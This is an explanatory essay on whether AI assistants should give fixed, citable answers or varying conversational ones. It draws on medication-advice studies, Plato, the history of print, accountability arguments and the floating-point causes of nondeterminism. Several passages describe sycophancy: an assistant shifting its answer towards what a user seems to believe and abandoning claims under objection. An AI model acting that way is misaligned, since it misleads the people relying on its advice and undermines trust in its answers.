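# Should AI Assistants Give Fixed, Citable Answers or Fluid Conversation?

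## What it means for an answer to be fixed, repeatable, consistent or citable

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The model generates a new reply each time instead of retrieving a stored one, so the reply can change with the day, the wording of the question and the person who asks. A printed encyclopedia gives every reader the same text, and people who study and use assistants disagree about how far assistants should do the same.

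Suppose someone wants to know whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) together. *Cautions with other medicines*, a web page from Britain's National Health Service, gives a one-line answer: it is safe to take ibuprofen with paracetamol or codeine. Now suppose Anna asks an AI assistant the same question on Monday, and Ben asks the same assistant on Thursday. Anna reads that most adults can take the two together. Ben reads that he should leave a few hours between them and ask a pharmacist first. When they compare notes, Ben has a screenshot but Anna has closed the window, and neither knows why the replies differed.

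### What each term means

Anna wants to show Ben what she read, so she needs *fixity*, which means that the wording of a text does not change after it is issued. Ben's screenshot has fixity, but anyone can doctor a screenshot. For a *citable answer*, the service also saves the reply with an identifier and a date, so that another person can retrieve exactly what the assistant wrote. Health pages follow a looser standard. Ireland's health service, the HSE, can revise its page on giving a child paracetamol with other medicines, but it prints the dates of the last review (19 July 2024) and the next (19 July 2027) at the bottom.

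*Repeatability* means getting the same words again from the same input. *Consistency* means getting the same advice, in whatever words, when someone repeats the question, rewords it or translates it, or when somebody else asks. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) point out in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* that two replies can mean the same thing with little wording in common, or differ in substance despite sharing most of their wording. "Take them together" and "do not take them together" give opposite instructions but differ by only two words. Researchers use these terms differently, and these three call sameness of meaning "repeatability" when the question is identical and "reproducibility" when it is reworded. Both count as consistency here, since neither requires the same words.

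*Stability over time* means that the substance of an answer stays the same across dates and model updates unless the facts change. If regulators found that the combination was dangerous, a good assistant would change its answer.

An *audit trail* is a log of what went into an answer, what came out and when, kept in a form that reveals tampering. It belongs to the operator, the company or public body that runs the assistant. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term more broadly to include the system's whole history, including who approved each change and which checks were waived.

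*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that argues against making models deterministic, describes another standard, between identical words and stable meaning. Individual replies may vary, but the mix of replies should stay the same. An assistant that gives a plain yes to seven askers in ten this month and the same share next month meets that standard, though Anna and Ben could still get different advice.

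### Having one without the others

None of these properties guarantees the next. Fixity is the easiest to mistake for reliability, because a saved page looks authoritative. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 British adults, most of whom had help from one of three 2024 models in assessing them. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The researchers published both answers with their article, so two contradictory answers are now fixed and citable.

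That was an extreme case among thousands of messages, and the wording did differ slightly. But answers can also vary when the input is identical. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that reviewed each patient's medicines ten times from the same data. Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) got highly consistent results. A saved copy of any one review would have recorded only one of the widely varying results the system could give. Consistency also depends a good deal on the topic and how it is measured. Dalla Pria and colleagues asked two commercial models 15 questions about bird flu, thirty times each, and found average similarity in meaning of 0.93 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

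In the opposite case, the output repeats perfectly but there is no record to prove it. A small model running on someone's own laptop, with the randomness switched off, may give the same reply every time and keep no log. Users of commercial services can also lose a record they counted on. *AI chatbot conversations should be archived* (2025) describes how its author, a blogger, mistook ChatGPT's history feature for a permanent archive until a reader reported that the link to a published conversation no longer worked.

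A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how models analyse customer comments, notes that "repeatability can preserve a systematic error". In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put 230 everyday questions about ibuprofen and acetaminophen to eight models, five times each, and checked the verdicts (yes, no, or not enough information) against the product labels. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, agreed with its own most common verdict in 93.6% of runs, but that verdict was right for only 54.8% of the questions. Many of its mistakes were cautious ones, since it approved only 14.9% of the doses that the labels forbid. GPT-4o-mini was nearly as consistent, at 92.6%, but approved 48.2% of those doses.

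A model's average performance can also stay stable over time while its individual replies vary a lot. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics problem to one frozen version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored 6,930 solutions from 0 to 1. The average score, 0.632, showed no drift over the three months, but individual scores varied widely (standard deviation 0.26). The average also rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, with a swing of about 14% of the scale, which Tschisgale and Wulff suspect was caused by busy servers.

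This makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, the chatbots' accuracy ratings on day 1 and day 14 matched exactly in 67.4% of cases, and their safety ratings in 83.3%. Some of the mismatch may reflect a change in the chatbots, but some could have appeared between two answers given on the same afternoon.

An audit trail can exist without a citable answer, and vice versa, because different people hold them. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, leading to a complaint months later. The customer's saved chat would show what the assistant wrote, but not which version of the model was running, which instructions the bank had added to the question, or who had approved them. The bank could also have all of that on file while the customer has no copy of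 the conversation.

### How an assistant composes an answer

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*, and adds it to the text. The model and software repeat this process until the reply is complete.

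*Temperature* sets how random the pick is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that a reply to the painkiller question can open with only three words. With invented but realistic numbers, the chances are:

| Opening word | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 100% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
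| "Generally" | 0% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| "It" | 0% | 2% | 10% | 19% |

At a temperature of 1, the chance that Anna's and Ben's replies open with the same word is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, so they are more likely to start with different words. The replies can then diverge further, because each later word depends on the earlier ones. A sentence that starts with "It", for example, may well go on "depends on your health".

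Dalla Pria and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google both set a default temperature of 1 for developers, on a scale from 0 to 2, and that most public chat services use the same setting. The randomness is deliberate because it keeps models from producing repetitive or degenerate text, as Tschisgale and Wulff explain. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which should make output repeatable, but tiny differences in the servers' arithmetic can still change the words. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models.

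Sampling is only one reason Anna's and Ben's answers can differ. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a test of five chatbots on diabetic nerve pain, warns that its results may not hold after model updates or changes to web retrieval, the interface or safety policies. Most of these affect the answer by changing the text the model receives before it answers.

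The model reads the operator's hidden instructions, which developers call the *system prompt*, before it reads the user's question. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company updates these instructions from time to time and publishes one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks the changes, has recorded cases where the instructions changed but the model's version number did not (Willison (2026), *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). When he asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, Claude's reply described further blocks of instructions for memory, past chats and web search. A model's account of its own instructions is weaker evidence than the instructions themselves, but this one fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

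Such a change can affect the answer a parent gets about a child's medicine. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the Indonesian edition of its documentation, gives three dated versions of the instructions for one model. The version of 30 October 2026 has a section on over-the-counter medicines for children that the version of 24 July lacks. Under that section, if web search is on, Claude should find the product's label and report the dose on it. If search is off, Claude should give no number from memory and should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. A parent who asked for a dose in August could get a number, while one who asked a model with the same name in November could get a referral. Two parents who asked at the same time in November could also get different answers if only one had search on.

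An answer can also depend on what the assistant has stored about the person. Claude's users can let it search their past chats and build up a memory from them, and they can save preferences about tone and format. Changing an answer because of who is asking is *personalization*, and some of it is plainly right. The NHS tells people on warfarin, which prevents blood clots, to talk to their doctor before they start ibuprofen. If Anna mentioned warfarin to the assistant last month, her answer should be different from Ben's. Consistency requires the same answer only when nothing relevant differs, and people will argue about what counts as relevant.

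The question's wording and everything earlier in the conversation also affect the answer. *Sycophancy* means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. If Ben had written "I'm sure it's dangerous to mix these, isn't it?", a sycophantic assistant would have leaned towards agreeing with him. Closed questions can have a similar but milder effect without sycophancy. Bean and colleagues saw participants ask questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model could reply. If the model answers only the question asked, the user may miss the diagnosis.

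When web search is on, the assistant also fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, a step called *retrieval*. A search on Thursday may return different pages from a search on Monday, or the same page after an edit, so even a perfectly repeatable model may receive different input.

Finally, the model itself changes. Between July and November 2026, newer versions replaced Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 on Anthropic's list of newest models, and Opus 5.5 joined Opus 5. Operators give some versions dated names, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, so that developers can keep using the same one. But OpenAI also retires models, and announced a shutdown date of 10 August 2026 for gpt-5.2-chat-latest. Once a model is gone, nobody can recover an old answer by asking again. Users of a chat service also may not know which model replied. For safety reasons, Anthropic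 uses Opus 5 to answer some questions addressed to its Fable 5 models, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

### Three positions

The contrast between fixed and fluid text is older than chatbots. *Fixed or Fluid?* (Levy, 1994) applied it to documents in the new media of the time. The contrast has since divided the debate over assistants into roughly three camps.

One camp wants assistants to behave like reference works. On this view, the painkiller question has an answer that everybody in the same situation should get and anybody should be able to point to afterwards. Bean and colleagues lean this way for medicine, where they expect that models will have to become more consistent before a public medical assistant can work. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) makes a related case for advice on computer security. Members of a public forum challenge and refine a reply, but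 the user of an assistant usually reads it alone, and conflicting advice across sessions may leave that user confused and less secure. Nogueira and Rein ask how something can be a source if nobody can trace it and check it. They want scholars to disclose chatbots as tools and not cite them. These views rest on an older idea about documents, which Brown and Duguid set out in *The social life of documents* in the early years of the web. A shared text, which Anna and Ben don't have, gives a community common ground even when its members disagree about what the text means.

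Others see an assistant as a conversation partner that is valuable because it adapts to the person. People often leave out important information. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of their transcripts and found that in 16 the user began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked, which a web page cannot do. *Stochastic CHAOS* defends variation for a different reason, arguing that replies may differ as long as the differences reflect the model's real uncertainty and not incidental differences in the computer's arithmetic.

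The remaining camp wants both fluid conversation and a citable record of it. *AI chatbot conversations should be archived* argues that much of a chat's value lies in the back-and-forth, where people test assumptions and correct errors, and that operators should treat the whole exchange as work worth keeping. Operators would let users export single conversations in standard formats and choose whether to keep or delete them. They would also provide stable identifiers for citation and save versions as a dialogue develops. Anna could then chat freely on Monday and still send Ben a link to exactly what she had read, though the answer Ben gets on Thursday might contradict it.

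## The arguments for fixed text and for live conversation

### Plato on writing

One of the oldest arguments for conversation over fixed text comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which Theuth, an Egyptian god, invents letters and promises that they will make people wiser. Thamus, the king, disagrees. He predicts that learners will rely on writing instead of their memories and gain only the appearance of wisdom. Socrates adds that a written text seems intelligent but "always gives one unvarying answer" when a reader questions it. The text also reaches both people who understand it and people who don't, and only its author can defend it against unfair attacks.

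Socrates objects just as strongly to speeches that performers recite to be believed, without letting listeners criticize them. He admires the teacher who knows the subject, works out what kind of person the pupil is, and chooses simple or complex words to suit. A pupil taught this way can defend the ideas and pass them on.

An AI assistant handles some of these complaints well. Anna can ask it whether the painkiller advice changes if she has a stomach ulcer, while a leaflet helps her only if it covers that question. The assistant can also simplify an answer for a teenager. Anthropic's instruction that Claude give no children's dose from memory tries to make it stay silent at the right moment, which Socrates also wanted. But a teacher gets to know a pupil over months, while the assistant has mostly what the user has typed.

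Defending an answer is harder for the assistant. If Anna objects to the advice, the assistant can give reasons for it. But it may instead agree with her out of sycophancy, and a claim that is dropped at every objection has hardly been defended. The assistant also can't defend an answer that has left the chat. If Anna forwards the reply and Ben pastes it into his own conversation, the model usually has no access to the exchange that produced it. The answer is then a piece of writing, with all the weaknesses Socrates complained about.

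Thamus's worry about writing is almost the same as one people now have about chatbots. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that older software let users inspect the steps of a task. A spreadsheet shows its formulas, and a search engine returns sources that the user has to compare. A chatbot combines these steps into one finished reply, and people who rely on it may gradually lose both the skill and the motivation to do the work themselves. Few people today would give up writing to have better memories, so the worry isn't decisive, but Thamus may well have been right that writing would weaken memory.

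Conversation with a machine also brings a problem that Socrates did not have with books, because a speaker that can answer questions can also change its answers. A reader can return to a book, find the same sentence in the same place, and show it to somebody else, so two people can check the unvarying answer that Socrates disliked. If Anna goes back on Thursday to argue with Monday's advice, she may get different advice and no sign that anything has changed. A pharmacist who changed advice this way would face questions from anyone who remembered Monday's, but nobody else saw Anna's conversation, and she closed the window.

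Plato's Socrates allows that a wise person may write things down as reminders for old age, and a saved chat would fit that description. The dialogue itself shows that a fixed text can do much more than remind. Perseus, an online library of classical texts, carries another translation, in which written words "always say only one and the same thing". The wording differs, but both versions translate the passage at 275d, a reference based on the page numbers of a sixteenth-century printed edition. A reader with any numbered edition, in any language, can find the line and dispute the translation.

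### Print and the correction of errors

Page references of that kind are part of the historical case for fixed text, which Eisenstein (1968) set out in detail in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*. Before printing, every scribe introduced mistakes, so a text got worse as it spread, and scholars spent much of their effort recovering what earlier ones had known. An early printer produced between 200 and 1,000 copies of a book at a time, all more or less alike, so a scholar who found a mistake could say exactly where it was. The printer could then publish a list of corrections, or errata, that applied to every copy, and the next scholar could start from the corrected text. Eisenstein points out that Jerome, who worked more than a thousand years before Erasmus, had no way to issue errata as Erasmus did in the sixteenth century.

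Eisenstein's examples show how much the survival of a text depended on luck before printing. In 1417 the book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of Lucretius's poem *De rerum natura*. That manuscript has since disappeared, and the survival of the one copy made from it was uncertain until a printer issued an edition in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600, and the poem has not been lost since. She concludes that "it seems to have been permanence that introduced progressive change".

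Fixed text preserved mistakes too. Renaissance readers believed that a collection of writings attributed to Hermes Trismegistus held the wisdom of ancient Egypt. Printers issued fifteen editions before 1500 and many more in the next century. The scholar Isaac Casaubon did not show until the early seventeenth century that the collection dated from the third century AD. Print gave Casaubon a stable text to examine, but it had also spread the error for well over a hundred years. Eisenstein called her ideas conjectures and warned that some might be unfounded.

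Her account of errata applies most directly to assistants. Suppose an assistant gives ten thousand people a wrong dose, in ten thousand different wordings. The developer can fix the model for the next person much faster than a publisher can reprint a book. But the developer cannot publish an erratum that identifies the faulty line, because no two users have the same line, and a user who reads about the problem in the news cannot easily tell whether their own answer was affected. Errata for conversations are still possible, but they depend on good logs, which would let the operator search for the faulty answers and write to the people who received them. A publisher usually can't do this, because it rarely knows who bought a book.

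The French sociologist Bruno Latour developed the idea of "immutable mobiles", records that can travel without changing, in *Visualisation and Cognition* (Latour, 1986). Eisenstein's history of maps shows why both properties matter. Sailors' hand-drawn charts were more accurate than early printed maps, but few people had seen them. Printers reproduced second-century maps alongside twelfth-century ones, and once readers could compare them side by side, the contradictions pushed them to work out which was right. An assistant's answers are mobile, since anyone with a phone can get one, but they are not immutable.

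### Documents as shared reference points

Latour and Eisenstein were mainly interested in how knowledge builds up. Brown and Duguid were more interested in what documents do for groups, and they warn against thinking of a document as a paper dart that carries information from one person to another. They borrow an example from the political scientist Benedict Anderson, who argued that newspapers helped create the American nation. Much of what they printed was gossip, but each reader knew that thousands of strangers were reading the same thing on the same day, and that gave scattered colonists a sense of belonging together.

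Brown and Duguid also call shared documents "the grounds for a fight", and describe CoNote, a 1990s tool that gave readers a place to argue. Students could attach comments to a web page at certain points but could not alter the page. Because the page stayed the same, later readers could compare each comment with the original and didn't have to repeat questions that somebody had already answered.

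They also draw on the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's idea of a "boundary object", something that different groups use in different ways while still recognizing it as the same thing. For example, a regulator, a pharmacist and a worried parent read the label on a packet of ibuprofen for different purposes, but they can all point to the same line when they talk to each other.

An assistant writes each user a private reply. When Anna and Ben disagree about painkillers, they are working from different texts, and neither can see the conversation that led to the other's advice. This is a real loss, but it is easy to overstate, because a shared text can come from somewhere other than the assistant. If both replies had linked to the same NHS page, Anna and Ben could have settled the matter quickly by reading it. The loss is worse when no such page exists, for example when the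 assistant has combined several sources into advice for one person's unusual situation.

### How fixed was print?

Historians have since questioned whether print was as fixed as Eisenstein supposed. Johns (2006), reviewing a book by the bibliographer David McKitterick, credits it with showing that early printing introduced a great deal of variation. Johns, a historian of science, argues similarly in his own work that the people who made, sold and read books made them uniform and trustworthy, and that the press was only one factor. The astronomer Tycho Brahe went to unusual lengths to produce such books. According to The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book*, a review of Johns's 1998 book of that name, Tycho printed his observations on his own press at his castle and delivered them by hand to noblemen and universities.

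Eisenstein had already conceded that early editions varied and that errata multiplied, but she replied that publishing errata at all required a new ability to locate mistakes and tell scattered readers about them. The two accounts may both be largely true, since printers could hardly have standardized books without a machine that made near-copies. Johns's account is more useful for thinking about assistants. If trust in print came from the machine, a technology that composes each answer anew can't earn trust in the same way. But if people had to build that trust through proofreading, trade rules and reputations, they might build something similar around AI answers. Adding a "permanent link" button would not be enough to create it, just as the printing press was not enough on its own.

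A version of the same argument took place over e-books in 2012 on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about scholarly publishing. The writer Nicholas Carr said a printed book is fixed in three ways: its pages stay the same between readings, all copies of an edition match, and authors and readers think of it as finished. He argued that e-books weaken all three because publishers can edit them remotely at almost no cost. The publisher Kent Anderson replied that publishers leave printed books alone because changing them is expensive, and that they do change them when they have enough reason. For example, after a printer used the wrong computer file for a Jonathan Franzen novel, the publisher pulped thousands of copies. Anderson added that if Amazon charged $15,000 to change an e-book, e-books would be fixed too.

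Carr's three kinds of fixity are a useful test for chat. A saved conversation can stay the same only as long as the operator keeps it unaltered. Each reply is in effect an edition of one copy, and few people think of it as a finished work. Anderson's point about money also applies, but in reverse. Once the type was set, printing the same text again was cheap and changing it was expensive. An assistant can vary every reply at no extra cost, but keeping an answer the same takes extra work because somebody has to store it, label it, and maintain the link. If Anderson is right about what keeps texts fixed, operators will do this work only when they have a reason to.

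David Levy rejected the contrast between old fixed media and new fluid ones. As Brown and Duguid report his argument, old and new media can each be fixed or fluid, and people have long mixed the two qualities with clay tablets, chalkboards and erasable pencils. They add that with digital technology, the material no longer determines whether a communication lasts. Ink used to leave a trace, unlike speech, but now a document can vanish from a screen and a whispered remark can end up on tape, as happened to Richard Nixon.

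This describes chatbots fairly well. A conversation can feel as fleeting as speech even though the operator keeps a complete log, and a user who assumes the history is permanent may find that a link no longer works. Levy's point weakens any argument that assistants must be fluid by nature, because somebody chooses which parts of an exchange last and who can see them.

### The accountability argument

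The case for a record doesn't rest only on the growth of knowledge. It also rests on what people owe each other when they tell each other things, and this part of the argument can be set out in steps:

1. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment. They should give reasons if challenged, and take the claim back if it proves false. Philosophers of language such as Robert Brandom have defended this view.
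2. To hold the speaker to that commitment, other people need to know what the speaker asserted.
3. If only the listener received the assertion and nobody can retrieve it, other people have no way to find out.
4. So nobody else can hold the speaker to it.

Eisenstein's history supports the second step. Officials were supposed to proclaim Magna Carta, the charter that limited the English king's powers, twice a year in every shire. By 1237 people were confused about which charter this meant. In 1533 anyone who opened a printed book of statutes could see from the table at the front how often later kings had confirmed the charter, and it is easier to hold a king to a promise that his subjects can look up.

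An objection to the second step comes from the *Phaedrus* itself. When Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up stories about Egypt, Socrates answers that people in the old days were content to listen to an oak or a rock, as long as it told the truth. On this view, it matters whether a claim is true, not who made it. This is partly right, since Anna doesn't need a record of who gave the advice if she can check it against the label on the packet. But people often ask an assistant because they can't judge the matter themselves. And after someone has been harmed, the label shows only what the advice should have been, so a record is still needed to show what the assistant said.

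The third step is also open to challenge, since people often hold each other to unrecorded speech. A pharmacist who gives bad advice at the counter leaves no transcript, but has a name, a licence and a memory, and the customer can come back the next day and ask what they meant. An assistant has none of these in any useful sense, so users need a record to hold it to what it said.

Even with a perfect record of an answer, someone has to take responsibility for it. That could be the model, the company behind the model or the user who repeats the answer.

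The model can give reasons, apologize and withdraw claims, but a withdrawal normally has no effect outside the conversation. If Anna gets the model to withdraw a claim on Monday, Ben may still get the same claim on Thursday. Ghosh and colleagues argue that nobody can hold a chatbot meaningfully responsible for its advice. That seems right for today's systems, which have no licence to lose and no money to pay.

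Print offers a good precedent for holding a developer responsible for a sentence that nobody at the company wrote, read or meant. In 1631 an English edition of the Bible omitted the word "not" from the seventh commandment, so that it read "Thou shalt commit adultery." Nobody had meant this, but the authorities fined the printers anyway. A company that trains a model and offers its output to the public as answers is in a similar position. Many copies of the "wicked Bible" contained the same error, so the printers could not deny it, whereas an assistant's user may have the only copy of a bad answer. If one company builds the model and another deploys it, as with the imaginary bank whose assistant recommends the wrong mortgage, the record also has to show which company's part went wrong.

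Users also take on a commitment when they pass an answer on. If Ben tells his father that the two painkillers are safe together, his father is trusting Ben. Scholars who disclose a chatbot as a tool, rather than cite it as a source, likewise vouch for the claim themselves. This is fair when the user can check the answer, but otherwise the blame falls on the person least able to prevent the mistake. Ghosh and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from the researcher Madeleine Elish and which is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

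So the commitment falls mainly on the companies, and on users only as far as they could have known better. This supports keeping a record that both sides can retrieve and neither can secretly change. It doesn't support giving everybody the same answer, because an operator can be just as accountable for two contradictory replies as for one. The record also doesn't need to be public, which is fortunate. Ghosh and colleagues describe how people who start by asking for homework help can end up telling a chatbot about their mental health. Many of them would say less if they thought of the chat as published.

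### What conversation does better

The first argument for fluid conversation, which Plato also made, is that it can adapt to the person. A printed page has one level of difficulty, and its author had to guess what readers would want to know. In conversation, the user can say "I didn't follow that" or ask "What about my case?" Ghosh and colleagues, who criticize chatbots, acknowledge that they have real benefits for people with certain disabilities, language learners, and people who struggle with ordinary software.

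Fluid text is also quicker to correct. Kevin Kelly's reply to Carr, The Technium's *Fixity vs Fluidity* (2012), matches each kind of fixity in a paper book with a kind of fluidity in an e-book, including the ability to improve a little at a time without waiting for a new edition. Carr accepted that this would help with guidebooks and manuals. It could matter a great deal for medical advice, since a fixed answer that was right in March may be dangerous by June. The drawback is that a correction made without notice helps later readers but leaves earlier ones believing the old version. Anderson thought digital text could handle this better than paper, because software can track every change, while print hides its revisions. Versioned encyclopedias already work this way, but a conversation has no edit history unless the operator creates one.

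Kelly also suggested that paper and screens might not be the only options, and imagined "sticky text" somewhere between the two. A chat that changes freely until the user presses "save" would be one example.

### The single answer

Another argument against fixed answers is that one official answer can hide a disagreement. *The Dilemma of the Direct Answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2020) described the underlying problem when direct answers came mostly from search engines and voice assistants. A person who gets a single answer doesn't have to read several sources, but also loses the chance to compare them. People must choose between convenience and diligence, and most people with a quick question will choose convenience.

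Ghosh and colleagues extend this into an argument against making the chatbot the default form of AI. A page of search results shows several sources and sometimes several opinions. A chatbot usually gives one reply, which looks objective even though the system has left out other ways of framing the question. Users can ask for alternatives, but only if they think to, and the reply often ends by suggesting what to ask next, which steers the conversation away from whether the answer was right. They think adding references can make things worse, because users assume somebody has already checked the answer. They also cite evidence that different companies' models give much the same reply to the same open-ended question.

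This is a strong criticism of single answers, but it doesn't favour fluid text over fixed text. Suppose pharmacists disagree about whether to leave a few hours between ibuprofen and paracetamol. Anna's assistant tells her to take them together, and Ben's tells him to wait. Neither learns that pharmacists disagree. Varying the answer from user to user has hidden the disagreement as well as one official answer would. An answer that set out both views would reveal it, and that answer could be fixed text, like an encyclopedia article.

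The argument does count against always picking the same side of an open question, because an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could then tilt a whole society's opinion in a way that one with varying answers would not. On contested questions, it is therefore sensible for an assistant to describe the disagreement consistently, giving everyone the same main positions. When a question has a settled answer, such as whether a dose is above the limit on the label, there are no opposing positions to balance, and an assistant that varies its answer will sometimes be wrong.

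Ghosh and colleagues want to move many tasks out of chat. They want more tools with a defined job, whose inputs and outputs the user can inspect, and interfaces with sliders, structured forms or simulations instead of an open text box. They mention Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user uploads and cites them in the text, as a partial example. For chatbots that remain, they suggest offering several answers to subjective questions and explaining the basis for each. They accept chat as one option among many but object to making it the only one.

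The proposal would help with some of the problems in this debate. A dose calculator that takes a weight and an age and returns a number is easy to test, and two parents who enter the same figures will get the same result. But a parent has to know that they need a dose calculator. One who types "my son is hot and won't stop crying" does not know that yet, and a conversation can help them work out what to ask. Much of the paper also concerns jobs, energy use and the concentration of economic power, which would change little if every chatbot answer were fixed and citable.

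Karl Werder, who studies digital innovation at the IT University of Copenhagen, draws a milder conclusion from the same variability. In *The Challenge of Consistency in Generative AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes asking a research assistant called ScholarGPT to define "stressor", a term from psychology. Its first definition covered stimuli, events and conditions. The second kept events but replaced the other two with demands and circumstances, and the third was simply anything that causes stress. Researchers who build questionnaires on different definitions may measure different things, even if the definitions look similar. Werder doubts that developers can easily remove this variation, because these systems work by recombining text, which is also part of what makes them good at explaining things. He suggests that researchers treat the assistant as a conversation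 partner, but take their final definitions and citations only from peer-reviewed papers that they have checked in the original.

This is good advice for scholars, who can have both the fluid conversation and the fixed source and use each for what it does well. But checking the source uses up some of the time that the assistant saved, which puts them on the diligent side of the direct-answer dilemma. The advice also assumes that there is an original to check. A psychologist can look up "stressor" in the article that introduced the definition, but someone who asks how to space out three medicines around a night shift may get an answer that no author has published, so the only original is the chat itself.

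## Why the same question can get different words

If a user loses the only copy of a chat, asking the same question again is very unlikely to recover the exact text at ordinary settings, because the model samples its words randomly. Even at a temperature of 0, the words often change because of how computers round numbers when adding them.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A language model calculates with *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets their size. The computer rounds off whatever doesn't fit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the American AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

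(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to this huge number but doesn't have enough digits to record the change, so it loses the 0.1. In the second line, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. On paper, the position of the brackets would make no difference. In another example from the post, adding eight numbers that should total zero in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals.

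Models are especially prone to rounding errors because they use numbers with few digits to save memory and time. BF16, a common format, holds only two or three significant decimal digits, while FP32 holds about seven. Many programs keep running totals in FP32, which reduces the errors but does not remove them.

### How a busy server changes the sum

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why that order would change between Monday and Thursday. The usual explanation is that the many processors on a graphics chip (GPU) work at the same time and add their shares to the total in whatever order they finish. Willison wrote in a post about the Thinking Machines article that he had believed this "like many others".

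A chip's processors can combine their shares of a calculation in a varying order, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that this almost never happens in the calculations behind a reply. Programmers can fix the order with very little loss of speed. In a test described in the lab's post, multiplying the same two large grids of numbers a thousand times on a GPU gave identical results every time. But in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), an identical rerun of a model matched exactly at only 30% of positions. The cause was one library's routine for *attention*, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. With that routine switched off, every rerun matched and the model ran no slower.

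The main cause is variation in how many other people are using the server. The server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*, which is larger when the server is busier, and the software uses the fastest way to do the sums for a batch of that size.

Suppose one step of Anna's reply requires the sum 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is 1012, on a chip that keeps three significant digits. When the server is busy, one processor adds the numbers from left to right. It gets 1004, rounds that to 1000, and loses the other two fours in the same way, so the total is 1000. When the server is quiet, some processors are idle, so the software splits the sum between two of them. One adds 1000 and 4 and gets 1000, while the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. The combined total is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

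A server has *batch invariance* if a request's result does not depend on how many others the server processes alongside it. Most servers lack it because they group the additions differently for different batch sizes. They would give Anna the same answer if they received exactly the same set of requests again, but she can't control what other people ask at the same moment. Reading a long prompt in pieces, or reusing work from an earlier request that began with the same text, can also regroup the additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes the output.

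These differences are tiny and usually harmless, because the most likely token tends to be much more probable than the next. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first run wrote "know" and the second wrote "have", and the rest of the two replies could then differ.

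### How much changes

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba, at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", while 8 said "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant code, all 1,000 replies were identical.

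The company measured the slowdown in a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The standard software generated 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42, about 62% longer than the standard software.

Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference between those replies changed no facts. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is typical by giving two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, again at a temperature of 0. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems (60%) but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Each model's accuracy barely changed with load, so the changes must have corrected answers about as often as they introduced errors. Maths problems have one right answer,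 though, and a change of wording can more easily change the meaning of advice.

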